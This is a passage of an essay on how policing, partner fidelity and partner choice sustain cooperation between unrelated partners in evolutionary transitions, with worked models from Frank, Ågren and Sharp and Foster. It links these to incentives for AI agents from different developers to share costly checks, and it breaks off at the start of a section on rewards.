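# Policing in egalitarian evolutionary transitions and cooperation between AI systems from different developers

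## Cheating, relatedness and the two kinds of major transition

In evolutionary biology, an egalitarian transition occurs when unlike, unrelated units join into one lasting whole and each keeps reproducing. The standard example is the cell of animals and plants, which began as a host cell with bacteria living inside it. Either party could have gained by taking from the other and giving less back, and biologists still disagree about why this did not destroy the partnership. A similar problem now arises between AI agents from different companies, where each agent uses a large language model to act towards a goal over many steps.

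Suppose a retailer, a supplier and a shipping firm each run an agent, each on a different developer's model, and the three agents have to arrange an order together. One of them ought to check that the goods are safe to ship. The check takes time and computing power, all three firms benefit from it, and each firm does best if another firm's agent does the work. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes an open standard for such arrangements, which lets agents advertise their abilities and delegate tasks to agents from other vendors. More than 150 organisations back the standard, and it runs in production in supply chains and financial services. However, the announcement is promotional and gives no figures on how often rival developers' models share a task.

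*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a text game to test whether an agent would skip the check. Each agent faces a choice in which one option is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. To do so, that other agent must pay a fee, *k*, and give up a reward of 0.35. In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner's moves and varied both the fee and the tested agent's share of the team's benefit. The agent then gains from checking only if its share exceeds 0.35 + *k*. With a fee of 0.10, checking takes 0.45 from the agent and brings the team 1, so the team gains overall, but an agent that receives less than 45% of the benefit loses by checking.

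OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share lay just below the boundary and always checked when it lay just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found similar generosity in a game where players pay into a shared pool and risk losing their savings if the pool misses a target. Even with scripted partners who made every contribution a waste, no model chose the selfishly best option of paying nothing. AI agents therefore don't always shirk when shirking would earn them more, but it would be rash to rely on their generosity if owners keep the agents that earn most and drop the rest.

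In biology, cheating means taking the benefits of others' cooperation while giving less than one's share. The word doesn't imply intention. A bacterium that lives off its host's sugar and returns nothing is a cheat, and the evolutionary question is whether bacteria of its kind leave more descendants than those that cooperate.

### What makes a transition

Genes work together in genomes, genomes in cells, cells in bodies, and some bodies in colonies. Each of these groupings arose through a major evolutionary transition. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) define such a transition by two conditions. First, the units become mutually dependent, so that units that could replicate independently before the transition can replicate only as part of the group after it. Second, conflict within the group is negligible, so that one can treat the group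 as a single organism.

Many cooperative groups fail one or both conditions. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed without soldiers or workers, so the colony is not a new individual. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but they fail the condition on conflict because 5–14% of individuals compete wastefully to become queens. West and colleagues judge that human societies fail both conditions, as does the partnership between legumes and rhizobia, the bacteria in root nodules that supply the plants with nitrogen. That partnership is still productive and widespread, so cooperation can be very useful even when the partners don't become one organism. This matters for AI agents because nobody needs a retailer's agent and a supplier's agent to fuse.

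### Hamilton's rule, and where it gives out

One reason to help another at a cost to oneself is that the other carries the same genes. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states when this is enough. Selection favours the costly help when

*rB* − *C* > 0,

where *C* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *B* the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and *r* their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance the two are to share the genes in question, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. Take a bird that gives up one chick of its own and thereby lets a full sister raise three more. With *r* = ½ the sum is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the genes behind the helping spread. Had the sister raised only one and a half extra chicks on average, the sum would be −0.25 and the helping would die out.

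When *r* = 0, the first term is zero however large *B* is, leaving only −*C*. A bacterium that gave up one offspring so that its host could have a thousand more would still be selected against if it got nothing in return. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) therefore calls kin selection, the spread of genes through help to relatives, "powerless" between unrelated partners.

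The rule allows cooperation between unrelated parties as long as the helper gains more than it loses. Helping is then mutually beneficial rather than altruistic, and an explanation has to show how the benefit returns to the helper. Relatedness still matters within each party. A host usually carries many bacteria of one species, and the reward for one bacterium's help reaches all of them. If they are clones, the reward goes to copies of the helper, but if they are a mixture of strains, a strain that contributes nothing also benefits. West and colleagues therefore expect bacteria to help their host much less when the strains are mixed, unless the host punishes strains that don't help.

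Even among relatives, satisfying the rule is not enough for a transition. A young insect, for example, may be able either to help rear its mother's further offspring or to leave and have its own. If the mother has one mate for life, the insect is related by ½ to both its full siblings and its own young, so it does best by choosing whichever option produces more offspring. If the mother takes a new mate, in a species where both sexes have two parents, the new siblings are half-siblings, related by only ¼. The insect then gains by helping only if this yields more than twice as many offspring as leaving. If helping yields between one and two times as many, the family does better when the insect stays, even though the insect would do better by leaving. A transition has to remove this conflict, and a larger benefit from cooperation may get the insect to stay without aligning its other interests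 with the family's. West and colleagues note that the transitions to complex bodies and insect colonies have occurred only in lineages with clonal groups or lifelong monogamy.

### Queller's two kinds

A host cell and a bacterium are not kin, so unions like theirs need a separate explanation. Queller's lecture slides, *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, condense a scheme from 1997 that divides the transitions into fraternal ones, between like and related units, and egalitarian ones, between unlike and unrelated units. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, adopts the same division but differs from Queller on what controls conflict in egalitarian transitions.

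| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Honeybee colony | Eukaryotic cell |
| Units | Like and exchangeable | Unlike and not exchangeable |
| Reproductive division of labour | Yes | No |
| First advantage | Economies of scale | Combination of different abilities |
| Control of conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence (Queller); fairness in reproduction (Szathmáry) |

A honeybee colony consists of one queen and her many daughters. Any female larva could become either a queen or a worker, depending on how the workers feed her. Such a group benefits early on from its size, because many helpers can raise or defend young better than one parent can. The workers then mostly give up reproduction, but they still pass on their genes indirectly, since the queen's offspring carry many of the same genes.

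Animals, plants and fungi are made of eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus. The mitochondria that supply these cells with energy descend from bacteria that an ancestral host cell took in. Host and bacterium had different abilities from the start, and neither could have replaced the other. Neither became a sterile helper. Mitochondria still carry their own genes and multiply, so they still have something to compete over. In most species, offspring inherit mitochondria only from the mother, so a mitochondrial gene loses nothing by making a plant unable to produce pollen, and it may gain if the plant puts the resources this frees into seeds. Plants have several such genes, so cheating still occurs within a union more than a billion years old.

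To become one, two separate lineages must above all change how they reproduce. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes egalitarian transitions as the linking of lineages that were once inherited independently. This happens, for example, when bacteria stop infecting each host afresh (horizontal transmission) and begin to pass from host parent to host offspring (vertical transmission).

### Three candidates for what holds unrelated partners together

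Biologists have three main explanations for the stability of such unions. In partner fidelity, partners stay together so long that helping the other brings benefits back to the helper or its descendants, as with bacteria that can reach new hosts only through their current host's offspring. In partner choice, an organism interacts with cooperative partners and avoids cheats, as a bumblebee does when it leaves a plant that offers too little nectar and does not return. In policing, members of a group stop other members from gaining by competing within it, as honeybee workers do when they eat other workers' eggs.

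Two further terms overlap with these. A sanction is a cost imposed, or a benefit withheld, because a partner failed to cooperate: legumes, for instance, send fewer nutrients to root nodules whose bacteria fix little nitrogen. Enforcement is the umbrella term, covering any action that evolved at least in part to reduce selfish behaviour within an alliance. Ågren and colleagues write the selfishness that a party suffers as

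*y* = Σ *βᵢzᵢ*,

where *zᵢ* is how selfish partner *i* is and *βᵢ* is how much the party deals with that partner. Imagine two partners, with selfishness 0.2 and 0.8, who each get half of one's dealings, so that *y* = 0.5. Moving nine tenths of the dealings to the better partner brings *y* down to 0.26. Forcing the worse partner to behave like the better one brings it down to 0.2. Partner choice works in the first way, and Ågren and colleagues place the legume's sanctions beside it. Some worker policing works in the second.

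How important enforcement appears depends partly on how it is defined, since anyone who counts partner choice as enforcement will find enforcement nearly everywhere. Ågren and colleagues do count it, and they argue that enforcement matters most where relatedness is lacking. West and colleagues suspect that the repression of competition was "relatively unimportant" in transitions between species, because clonal bacteria that pass from parent to offspring have little competition to repress.

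The two camps disagree about the bobtail squid, which picks up luminous bacteria from the sea in every generation and gets rid of those that do not glow. Ågren and colleagues argue that this eliminates nearly all selfishness and makes the alliance as cooperative as a single organism. West and colleagues argue that the alliance falls short of a major transition because too much conflict remains and the partners do not depend on each other. West and colleagues seem to be right about mutual dependence, but Ågren and colleagues need only the weaker claim that enforcement can keep strangers cooperating without shared inheritance, and the squid is good evidence for that. West and colleagues also call many of their ideas tentative and note that there is no formal theory for unions between species.

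### The honeybee is the wrong precedent

The best-known policing in nature occurs in a fraternal system, the honeybee colony. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers destroy these eggs, and Queller uses relatedness to explain why. If a queen mates only once, a worker is related by ⅜ to a sister's son and by only ¼ to a son of the queen, so kin selection gives it no reason to interfere. But honeybee queens mate tens of times, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker is related by only ⅛ to a half-sister's son and still by ¼ to a son of the queen, so kin selection favours eating other workers' eggs.

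This policing therefore gives the worker more brothers, which benefits her indirectly under Hamilton's rule because they are related to her. Unrelated partners get no such indirect benefit, so any partner that polices the others has to benefit directly.

Honeybee policing also evolved late. Queens with many mates appeared only after insect colonies with sterile castes had evolved under monogamy. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) reports the biologist Boomsma's view that worker policing affected only the later elaboration of colonies, and replies that it helped keep some colonies stable as they grew more complex. The review concentrates on fraternal transitions, so even if Bourke is right, the origin of the eukaryotic cell remains unexplained. Experiments on honeybees can show that policing suppresses cheating, but not that it would arise among unrelated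 individuals.

### Strangers without genes

AI systems have no genes, so "unrelated" here means that different companies trained the models separately and different owners run them for their own benefit, however similar their training may have made them. When the retailer's agent performs a check that saves the supplier money, this is again the *r* = 0 case, because none of the saving returns to the retailer or the developer of its model unless a contract, repeat business or some penalty sends it back. The agents can also stop working together, which makes them more like the legume and its bacteria than the nucleus and its mitochondria.

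Copies of one model are more like clones than unrelated individuals, although even copies may work for rival owners. Experiments that use the same model for every agent are therefore a poor guide to groups of models from several developers. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* adds that, among copies, an agent that responds to the stakes can play the same way as one that follows a fixed rule, which makes such experiments harder to interpret.

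Several kinds of evidence bear on mixed groups. Theorists have modelled mathematically when suppressing a cheat benefits the individual that does it, and when shared fate or the ability to choose partners makes suppression unnecessary. Genomes, cells and living symbioses preserve traces of old conflicts. Biologists and economists have added or removed sanctions among organisms and people to see what changes. Researchers have also experimented on groups of AI agents with and without the power to punish, and observed pricing algorithms and agent markets already in use.

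## Models of policing: when suppressing a cheat pays the one who does it

A party that polices unrelated partners has to benefit from doing so. The biologist Steven Frank built the best-known model of how this can happen. In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995), he argued that self-restraint among relatives can't by itself produce complex groups, and that members must also police one another. After letters from colleagues showed some confusion about the algebra, he worked through it more fully in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (1996).

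### Competition without police

Suppose the members of a group compete for a common resource. Let *z* be how hard one member competes and *z̄* the group's average. The member's fitness is

*w* = (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*).

The first factor is the member's share relative to the average share. The second is the group's output, which falls as members compete harder. For example, an animal that overgrazes a common pasture eats more than its neighbours, but the pasture then yields less for all of them.

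Take five unrelated members who all compete at 0.1, so that each has a fitness of 0.9. If one of them moves up to 0.2, the average rises to only 0.12, and that member's fitness becomes (0.2/0.12) × 0.88 = 1.47. Restraint is therefore unstable, and competition escalates until the gain in share no longer outweighs the loss in output. When everyone competes at *z*, a small increase by one member raises its fitness at the rate (1 − *z*)/*z* through its larger share. The increase also raises the group's average at the rate *r*, and each unit of that costs the member 1/*z*. The two effects balance when (1 − *z*)/*z* = *r*/*z*, which gives

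*z*\* = 1 − *r*.

Here *r* is a member's average relatedness to its group, including itself. Strangers have a relatedness of 0 to each other, but each member has a relatedness of 1 to itself, so in a group of *N* strangers *r* = 1/*N*. For the five members *r* = 1/5, and competition settles at 0.8. Each then has a fitness of 0.2, although each could have had nearly 1 if all had held back. No member gains by changing its level of competition alone, since one that competed at 0.9 would get 0.198 and one that competed at 0.7 would get 0.197.

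### Adding the police

Now let each member also invest an amount *a* in policing, at a cost of *c* per unit. If the group's average investment is *ā*, policing suppresses a fraction *ā* of the competition, and the members share that part of the resources equally. Fitness becomes

*w* = [*ā* − *ca* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*].

Consider a rare mutant that polices in a population where nobody else does. Everyone competes at 1 − *r* and has fitness *r*. The mutant competes as hard as its neighbours, so *z*/*z̄* = 1 and the first bracket reduces to 1 − *ca*. Its own policing raises the group's average to *ā* = *ra*. Substituting these values gives

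*w* = *r*(1 − *ca*)[1 + *a*(1 − *r*)].

For a small investment this exceeds *r* whenever 1 − *r* is greater than *c*. Policing therefore spreads from zero if

*r* < 1 − *c*.

With five strangers and *c* = 0.1, the condition holds easily, since 0.2 < 0.9. If one member polices fully (*a* = 1), it suppresses a fifth of the competition, and output rises from 0.2 to 0.36. That member keeps nine tenths of this, or 0.324, while the other four, who do no policing, get the full 0.36 each. If all five police fully, each gets 0.9. If one of them then stopped, it would no longer give up 0.1, but output would fall from 1 to 0.84 even if nobody competed harder than before, so it would be worse off.

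The condition also means that policing spreads more easily when relatedness is low. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing can raise their fitness only a little. At *r* = 0.95, for example, fitness without policing is 0.95, and a policing cost of 0.1 per unit outweighs the benefit. Non-relatives have much lower fitness without policing, so even policing with a high cost can raise it.

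### What happens as the group grows

In a larger group of strangers *r* is smaller, so Frank's condition becomes easier to meet, even though a member of a group of 100 receives only a hundredth of what its policing adds. With *c* = 0.1, the first small unit of policing adds fitness at a rate of 0.14 in a group of five and only 0.009 in a group of 100. But the fitness a member gives up by policing also shrinks, because the equation multiplies *ca* by the group's output. In the group of 100, competition has reduced output to 0.01, so a member gives up only 0.001 per unit of policing.

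El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, objected to this assumption. They found that when the cost of policing does not fall as selfishness takes over, selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness. A simple way to see why is to subtract the whole cost from the mutant's fitness, which becomes *r* + *ra*(1 − *r*) − *ca*, so policing spreads only if *c* < *r*(1 − *r*). The right-hand side is close to zero near *r* = 1, where there is little selfishness to suppress, and near *r* = 0, where too little of the benefit returns to the member that polices.

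| Unrelated members | *r* | Highest *c* at which policing spreads, if the cost shrinks with output | Highest *c*, if the cost is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

With a fixed cost of 0.1, policing can start among eight strangers but not among nine. Which column applies depends on what policing uses up. Frank's version is reasonable if members devote a tenth of their resources to policing and members of poor groups have few resources. The last column is more accurate if policing means a fight that is equally dangerous in rich and poor groups. I would not rely much on Frank's claim about low relatedness for large groups without knowing which of these holds.

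 The safer reading is that his model supports policing in small groups of strangers, and in large ones only where policing is very cheap.

El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing does worse when relatives compete with one another. The example of the five strangers shows why the scale of competition matters. The one that polices gets 0.324, more than the 0.2 that members of groups without police get, so policing spreads if offspring from all groups compete for the same places. If the offspring of the five compete only among themselves, policing dies out because the policer's neighbours get more than it does, 0.36. El Mouden and colleagues found that selection maintains existing policing more readily than it starts new policing, so a group that relies on policing today may have formed for some other reason.

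### Why suppression may stay partial

In the simplest version of Frank's model, if policing spreads at all, it keeps increasing until it suppresses all competition. El Mouden and colleagues showed that this result also depends on assuming that policing restores everything the group lost through selfishness. If part of the loss is permanent, full policing does not evolve.

The returns to policing can also level off because of how competitors respond. Output is 1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*, so raising average policing by 0.1 adds 0.08 to output when members compete at 0.8, but only 0.01 when they compete at 0.1. If competing costs nothing, members respond to policing by competing harder. In the group of five with *c* = 0.1, competitiveness rises towards (1 − *r*)/[*r*(1 − *c*)] = 4.4, more than five times its level without policing. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure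 is harmless at depth but makes it burst at the surface. If policing suddenly stopped, competition at that level would destroy the group.

It is more realistic to assume that competing also takes effort. Heavy policing then makes that effort a waste, so members compete less and further policing has less to suppress. Frank found that intermediate levels of both competing and policing are common in this case. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, likewise showed for insect societies that policing can remove the incentive to act selfishly as well as suppress selfish acts. A worker gains little by laying eggs if other workers will eat them.

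Genetics gives another reason to expect incomplete policing. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, rebuilt Frank's model with explicit genes in families of full and half siblings. Without police, they recovered his result for competition, where *z*\* is ½ for full siblings and ¾ for half siblings. But they also found stable mixtures in which individuals that police live alongside "civilians" that don't. New mutations can move such a mixture towards Frank's endpoint, but the number of generations this takes is on the order of the inverse square of the mutation rate. At one relevant mutation per million births, that would be about a trillion, and Brandvain and Wade conclude that few species last long enough to reach the endpoint.

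### Stronger members do most of the policing

So far every member has had the same resources. Frank's 1996 paper lets them differ and finds that small differences in resources produce large differences in policing. If a member's resources exceed the average by *α*, its investment in policing at equilibrium is

*a*ⱼ = *a*\* + *α*/*c*,

where *a*\* is the average investment. In one of Frank's examples *c* = 0.1, the average investment is 0.75, and half the members have 7.5% more resources than average while the other half have 7.5% less. The richer half invest 0.75 + 0.075/0.1 = 1.5, twice the average, and the poorer half invest nothing. After paying for policing, a rich member has 1.075 − 0.15 = 0.925 left, which is exactly what a poor member has. The rich members spend their whole advantage on keeping order.

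Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives several reasons why the strong should take over policing. They have more to gain if they control most of the group's reproduction, they can control weaker members more easily, and a given investment in policing uses a smaller fraction of their fitness. This matters for unions between unlike partners, since a host is usually far larger than any one of its symbionts.

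### Second-order free riding

In the group of five, the four members that did not police did better than the one that did. Benefiting from policing without contributing to it is called second-order free riding, and it is the standard objection to explaining cooperation by punishment.

The problem can be seen in a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that grows by some factor and is then shared equally. Models usually add punishers who contribute to the pot and also pay a cost to impose a larger fine on every player who did not, as in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026). Suppose four of five players pay in 10 each and the fifth pays nothing. The pot doubles to 80 and everyone receives 16, so the contributors gain 6 each and the cheat gains 16. Two of the contributors then each spend 2 to fine the cheat 6. The cheat and the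 two punishers end up with 4 each, less than the 6 kept by each contributor who did not punish.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators that don't punish gradually displace those that do. Once punishers are scarce, cheats can exploit the cooperators again. Cooperators could also stop the exploitation by withdrawing from the game, but they would then lose the benefits of cooperating.

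One reply is that punishers can still end up better off than if the cheating had continued. Punishment may lower a cheat's payoff, or it may induce the cheat to contribute. If the fined player pays in 10 in the next round, the pot reaches 100 and every player gains 10 instead of 6. Each punisher then recovers the 2 it spent on punishment and makes a profit of 2. Non-punishers still do better than punishers because they receive the same gain without that expense.

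Frank's 2003 paper applies this reasoning to ostracism. Members cooperate or cheat in a first period, cooperators may pay to expel cheats, and whoever remains interacts again in a second period. Policing starts to spread if

*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *d*),

where *d* is the cost of cooperating and *K* is the weight of the second period relative to the first. With five strangers and *d* = 0.3, the policing cost must be below 0.14 if the two periods count equally, but it can be as high as 0.71 if the second counts five times as much. Expelling a cheat thus pays when the group has a long future. Frank says only that this return "partly overcomes" second-order free riding, since in a group of strangers it reaches the punisher in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the group.

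Other replies change how punishment is organised. In pool punishment, players contribute to a fund for punishing cheats before the game begins, much as people pay taxes for a police force. *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* credits this arrangement with stabilising cooperation but notes that players must contribute even when there is nobody to punish. It proposes instead that players willing to punish cheats also punish those who fail to punish. This works without a fund, but only because the model excludes players who punish cheats but spare non-punishers. If such third-order free riders could arise, they would destabilise cooperation again.

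*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) presents a model that combines punishment with reciprocity. In the model, a population made up only of punishers is vulnerable to unconditional cooperators, who never punish. As they spread, cheating returns. A small, lasting minority of cheats prevents this by keeping the unconditional cooperators from taking over. If the model is right, eliminating every cheat could weaken the policing that keeps cheating rare.

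Ye, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing returns to scale*, argue that all earlier solutions depend on stringent assumptions. In their own model, punishers can dominate the population if contributions become sufficiently more productive as more players contribute. This is also an assumption, and many shared tasks don't meet it. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* argues more generally that models solve the problems of cheating and second-order free riding together when some other mechanism already favours cooperation, such as reputation, voluntary participation or interaction among neighbours. On this view, punishment strengthens cooperation that has another source of support and shouldn't be expected to work alone.

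### The arithmetic of worker policing

Honeybee workers avoid part of this difficulty because relatedness gives them a reason to police, and the strength of that reason depends on how many mates the queen has had. If *k* is the effective number of mates, two workers share a father with probability 1/*k*. Averaged over the sons of full sisters (⅜) and half-sisters (⅛), a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is

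⅛ + 1/(4*k*).

This equals ¼, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, when *k* = 2. If the queen has more than two effective mates, workers gain by removing other workers' eggs. Francis Ratnieks derived this threshold in 1988, a year before he and a colleague reported such policing in honeybees. Frank's 2003 paper uses a scale on which these relatedness values are twice as large, but the threshold is the same.

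The number of mates, *k*, must be an effective number because some males father more offspring than others. If a queen mates twice and one male fathers 80% of her daughters, two workers share a father with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so *k* is only about 1.5. *Inclusive fitness theory* (Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster, 2001) reports that workers of the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica* police in colonies whose queen has mated several times but not in those whose queen has mated once. This is good evidence that relatedness matters, although unequal paternity puts some of the policing colonies below the threshold.

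Workers in other species police even though relatedness predicts that they shouldn't. Queens of the European hornet have 1.11 effective mates and those of the common wasp 1.90, yet workers in both species remove worker-laid eggs. Foster and Ratnieks (2001) offer an explanation in *The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing*. Workers in many ants, and probably in other social insects, kill some males so that the colony can raise more of their sisters, to whom they are more closely related. They can't tell the sex of the queen's eggs, so they kill her sons as larvae, after the colony has invested food in them. Worker-laid eggs are always male, and workers can recognise and remove them with almost no loss to the colony. In the model, selection favours policing however many mates the queen has, if more than 23% of the investment in a killed larva is lost.

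Policing also pays below the threshold if worker reproduction makes the colony less productive. Frank models this loss as a substitution rate, the number of the queen's sons that each worker's son displaces. With a once-mated queen, policing pays if the rate exceeds ⅜ ÷ ¼ = 1.5. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports a similar view, that workers police to raise the colony's efficiency and not purely because of relatedness. Between unrelated partners, only the gain in efficiency could motivate policing.

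### A shared cell makes enforcement pay

The general definition of enforcement by Ågren and colleagues covers both motives. They call a trait *z* selfish if, without enforcement, increasing it raises the fitness of its bearer and lowers the fitness of others. Let *y*(*a*) be the selfishness that a party suffers when it invests *a* in enforcement. The investment enforces cooperation if

d*y*/d*a* < 0,

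so that more investment means less selfishness suffered. In the group of five, *y* = (1 − *ā*)*z̄*, and one member's full policing lowers it from 0.8 to 0.64. A trait that happens to suppress cheats but evolved for another reason is only a by-product, which can make the definition hard to apply to living organisms whose history nobody observed.

Ågren and colleagues then adapt Frank's model to the replicating molecules in a primitive cell. Each molecule can copy itself faster at the others' expense, or spend part of its time blocking the machinery that makes such selfish copying possible. Blocking takes time from the molecule's own copying, so the cost *C* lowers its success in the race against the others:

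*w* = [*A* + (1 − *A*) *z*(1 − *Ca*)/(*Z*(1 − *CA*))] × [1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*].

Capital letters *A* and *Z* stand for the averages within the cell. Without enforcement, selfishness again settles at 1 − *R*, where *R* is average relatedness within the cell. With five unrelated molecules, selfishness is 0.8, so sharing a cell produces little cooperation directly. But enforcement spreads from zero whenever *C* < 1, at any relatedness short of complete identity, and keeps rising until no selfishness remains. In Frank's version, enforcement among five unrelated individuals could spread only if its cost was below 0.8.

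Enforcement can spread only because it improves the cell's output, the last bracket. If it didn't, that bracket would become 1 − *Z* and enforcement would spread only if *R* > 1, which is impossible. The molecules police each other only because they all depend on the same cell, though Ågren and colleagues note that this shared dependence doesn't prevent conflict.

This is the strongest theoretical case for policing among unrelated units, but El Mouden and colleagues' objection about the fitness lost to policing still has some force. The equation multiplies the loss from blocking by the cell's output, so a molecule loses little by blocking when selfishness has greatly reduced that output. This assumption is easier to defend here than in Frank's general model, because a molecule that spends time blocking others falls behind only in competition for a share of the cell's already reduced output.

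A second model concerns bacteria living inside early complex cells. When two sex cells fuse, each brings its own bacteria, and a strain that kills the other's bacteria doubles its own transmission. Killing therefore spreads if it reduces the fused cell's fitness by less than half. Once killers are common, they meet each other, both sets of bacteria die, and the fused cell leaves almost no offspring. If a gene in the host's nucleus destroys one parent's bacteria in advance, reducing the cell's fitness by *C*, the cell has a fitness of 1 − *C* instead of nearly zero. The host does not need to be related to the bacteria, because it benefits directly from preventing them from killing each other.

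Ågren and colleagues built six such models, covering systems from molecules to plants and their pollinators, and in each they found conditions under which enforcement evolves. Every model assumes from the start that the parties have a workable means of enforcement, which limits how far the result generalizes.

### The conditions these models share

Policing usually requires some way of detecting selfish behaviour. Foster and Ratnieks assume that workers can tell a worker's egg from a queen's egg but cannot tell whose son a larva is, so policing has to happen at the egg stage. In Frank's first model, however, the police suppress part of all competition and divide the proceeds equally, so they don't need to recognise individuals or remember what they did.

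A punisher must also lose little relative to what it recovers. A worker loses almost nothing by eating an egg, but when a larva is killed, some of the food in it is lost. Ågren and colleagues suggest that many forms of enforcement may arise in a cooperative system over evolutionary time until one appears that takes little from the enforcer. If the loss from punishing is fixed, this condition is hard to meet in a large group of strangers. The table above shows that in a group of 100, a punisher would have to give up less than a hundredth of its potential fitness.

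The punisher also needs a stake in the group. Among strangers, that stake is a share of the group's present or future output. In the protocell model, policing fails as soon as enforcement stops improving that output. The stake can also be too small, as when the punisher's offspring compete mainly against those of neighbours who get the same benefits without policing.

Finally, the punisher needs power over the cheat. Honeybee workers have power over larvae because they control their feeding. Workers of *Melipona* bees, however, seal each larva in a cell with enough food to become either a queen or a worker, so the larva can determine its own caste. Ratnieks and colleagues calculate that a larva's own interests favour becoming a queen 20% of the time, and report that 21–22% of females do so. West and colleagues give a lower figure of 5–14%. The workers kill the surplus queens soon after they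 emerge, but the colony has already lost their labour. Power can also come from numbers. In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, low-ranking workers take turns holding down a high-ranking worker that challenges the breeding female, sometimes for days, until she loses her rank and with it her chance to breed.

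## Models of shared fate and partner choice

The policing models assume that members can gain by competing within their group. Partner fidelity removes much of that gain, while partner choice leaves the conflict in place but lets one side avoid poor partners. In the simplest case, the two sides are a host and its symbiont, the smaller partner that lives in or on it.

### How help returns to the helper

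Some bacteria that live inside an insect use part of their energy to make a vitamin the insect lacks. The insect grows better and lays more eggs. Each egg carries some of the bacteria, so the strain that makes the vitamin ends up in more insects. A strain that did not make the vitamin might multiply faster inside its host, but it would pass to fewer young insects.

Sachs and colleagues (2004), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, distinguished this feedback from partner choice. Foster and Wenseleers (2006), in *A General Model for the Evolution of Mutualisms*, then identified three conditions for cooperation between species. The benefit of helping must be large relative to the fitness the helper loses, and the partners must stay together long enough for the benefit to return to the helper. The symbionts in one host must also be closely related, or rival strains will receive much of that returned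 benefit.

A small example shows why the partners have to stay together. Suppose a host with a helpful strain has three offspring, and a host with a cheating strain has two. The cheating strain puts the energy it saves into growth and sheds twice as many cells into the surroundings as the helpful strain does. A fraction *h* of young hosts lose their parent's strain and pick one up from the surroundings (horizontal transmission).

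In a population made up almost entirely of helpers, each helping strain infects three young hosts on average. A rare cheat infects 2(1 − *h*) of its own host's young. For every parent there are also 3*h* young hosts open to infection from outside, and the cheat gets twice a helper's share of these, or 6*h*, for a total of 2 + 4*h*.

| Young hosts infected from outside | New hosts per helper | New hosts per rare cheat |
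|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 |

Cheating becomes advantageous once more than 25% of young hosts get their bacteria from outside. Between 25% and 50%, helpers and cheats coexist because the cheat's advantage shrinks as other cheats fill the surroundings with their cells. At 40%, for example, a rare helper among cheats infects 2.2 young hosts, while each cheat infects 2. Above 50%, the helpers die out.

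### Rivals inside the same host

The example gives each host a single strain. Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, allow several strains to share a host. The host invests *a* in its symbionts and a symbiont invests *b* in its host, each on a scale from 0 to 1, while *x* and *y* measure how much each side gains from the other's help. If the host can't favour one strain over another, their equation for a symbiont's fitness reduces to

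*W* = (1 − *b*) + *xya*[*Rb* + (1 − *R*)*b̄*],

where *b̄* is the average investment among symbionts and *R* is the relatedness of the strains within a host. One more unit of help costs the symbiont 1 and returns *xyaR*, so helping pays only if

*xyaR* > 1.

With the model's standard values, *x* = *y* = 2, and a host that invests fully, this means *R* must exceed ¼. A bacterium whose strain has the host to itself (*R* = 1) gets back 4 units for each unit it invests. With ten equally common strains (*R* = 0.1), it gets back 0.4, because the other nine strains share the reward without having contributed.

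Similarly, the host benefits from investing in its symbionts only if *xyb̄* > 1, so their average help must already exceed ¼. Neither side gains by being the first to help, so Sharp and Foster start their simulations with some cooperation on both sides. Their model can explain how cooperation grows or collapses, but not how it first arose.

Cooperation can also break down when the association lasts too long. A human generation takes about 30 years, while gut bacteria reproduce within hours, so strains compete inside one person for a great many generations. If helping slows a strain's growth by 1% per generation, its numbers relative to a rival that doesn't help fall to 37% of their starting level after 100 generations and to 0.004% after 1,000. Bacteria that divide every three hours reach 1,000 generations in about four months. In the simulations, cooperation collapses under these conditions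 even when relatedness is high, because mutation and immigration keep supplying rivals. Sharp and Foster accept that host and symbiont may still act as a unit in some cases of vertical transmission, such as bacteria that live inside insects' cells.

*A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* reaches a more favourable conclusion about feedback. It models plants and root fungi that exchange resources. A partner that receives more grows larger, gathers more and has more to give at the next step. Over part of the range of possible exchanges, a change that harms the plant also harms the fungus, and cooperation is stable without any measure against cheats. However, the feedback is between one plant and one fungus, so no rival fungus takes a share of the return. The two models are compatible if the number of rivals determines whether shared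 benefit is enough to keep cooperation stable.

### Rewards that follow the helper

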